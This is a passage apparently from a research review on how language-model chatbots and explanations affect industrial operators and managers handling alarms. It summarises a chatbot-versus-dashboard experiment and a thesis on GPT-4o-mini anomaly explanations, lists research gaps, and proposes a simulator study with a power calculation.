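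The largest of these experiments did use a language model. For *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) recruited 134 managers online, most of them responsible for operations or production. Each manager used either a chatbot built on GPT-4o or a conventional dashboard. Both tools gave access to the same simulated factory data, including machine signals, alarms and maintenance records.

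Everyone did three tasks, from easiest to hardest. The first was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the later ones required combining more pieces of information. The table gives the estimated average score, as a percentage of the maximum, and the time taken.

| Task | Score, chatbot | Score, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93.3% | 85.7% | 81 s | 118 s |
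| Medium | 86.6% | 82.7% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hard | 47.0% | 50.2% | 380 s | 339 s |

People were clearly faster with the chatbot than with the dashboard on the easy task. They also scored higher, but that result is less certain because only one of two analyses found a significant difference. The differences in the medium and hard tasks could all be due to chance. Figliè and colleagues suggest that a dashboard keeps many figures in view at once, while chatbot users have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them.

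Participants rated their mental workload after each task on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. Workload was lower with the chatbot, but the gap was less than half as large on the hard task as on the easy one. According to the paper's discussion, this advantage disappeared on the hard task, but the paper's estimate of the gap there is still clearly above zero. Chatbot users therefore found the hard task less demanding, although they scored no better on it. If operators also find an alarm easier to deal with after reading a language model's text, that does not show they dealt with it correctly.

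Managers were no more willing to base a decision on the chatbot alone than on the dashboard alone. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could first check its answer with another analytical tool. This result is relevant to operators because they usually have other instruments, but it reflects only what people said they would do.

The experiment has other limits. Task order was fixed, so practice and fatigue may have affected the results. The medium and hard tasks had more than one defensible answer, but the score measures agreement with the researchers' solution. The researchers planted no wrong answers in the chatbot, so the results don't show whether managers would have noticed them.

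### The missing experiment

A short literature search in December 2026 found no experiment in which working operators read a language model's reasoning trace about an alarm and then had to act. The closest study it found was *AXIS*, Siddhartha Dutta's 2025 master's thesis on explaining anomalies in a water-treatment plant. Dutta gave GPT-4o-mini the detector's feature attributions, technical documents about the plant and a catalogue of known cyberattack methods. The model then wrote a summary of each anomaly with possible causes, effects and remedies.

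Six people with little or no industrial experience compared these explanations with the bare attributions. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.0 to 4.5 out of 5, and their reported mental effort fell from 3.5 to 2.3. All six gave the explanations the highest score for trustworthiness, but in a separate assessment of eight such texts, the descriptions of physical consequences scored 1.25 out of 2 for accuracy. The thesis also limited the comparison to attacks for which the attribution had identified the right component, so the participants never saw an explanation based on a wrong attribution.

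| Study | People | Explanation | Wrong advice | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brorsson and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | 14 operators | Charts | None planted | Opinions, predictions of the model's output |
| Dix and colleagues | 5 operators | Charts and alarm messages | None planted | Ratings |
| Dutta and colleagues (2025) | 30 people | The agent's reasons | Yes, at three levels of accuracy | Diagnoses, time, surveys |
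| Figliè and colleagues | 134 managers | Language-model answers | None planted | Decisions, time, workload |
| Dutta | 6 non-experts | Language-model explanations | None planted | Ratings |

None of these studies combines working operators, language-model text, wrong advice and measured decisions. The effect of reasoning traces on operators is therefore unknown in several specific respects:

- whether operators open a trace during an alarm flood, and how much of it they read
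- whether they consult fewer instruments afterwards
- how many false alarms they act on and how many real ones they dismiss, compared with seeing the alarm alone
- whether a raw trace, a summary and a post-hoc explanation have different effects
- whether any effect lasts after months of use and many false alarms

Researchers could answer most of these questions with a training simulator. Amazu and colleagues' simulator recorded when participants acknowledged or silenced alarms, which procedures and process screens they opened, how quickly they intervened and whether the plant shut down. If researchers added a trace to some alarms, including false ones, they could see whether people who had read it still looked at the other screens, without having to ask them how careful they had been.

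Such an experiment need not be very large. Suppose operators act on 50% of false alarms when they see no trace and 35% when they see one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 170 judgements of false alarms in each condition. Fourteen operators, the number who took part in the EXPLAIN sessions in Sweden, would provide 168 per condition if each judged 12 false alarms with a trace and 12 without. This calculation treats every judgement as independent. If traces help some operators and mislead others, the experiment would need more people.
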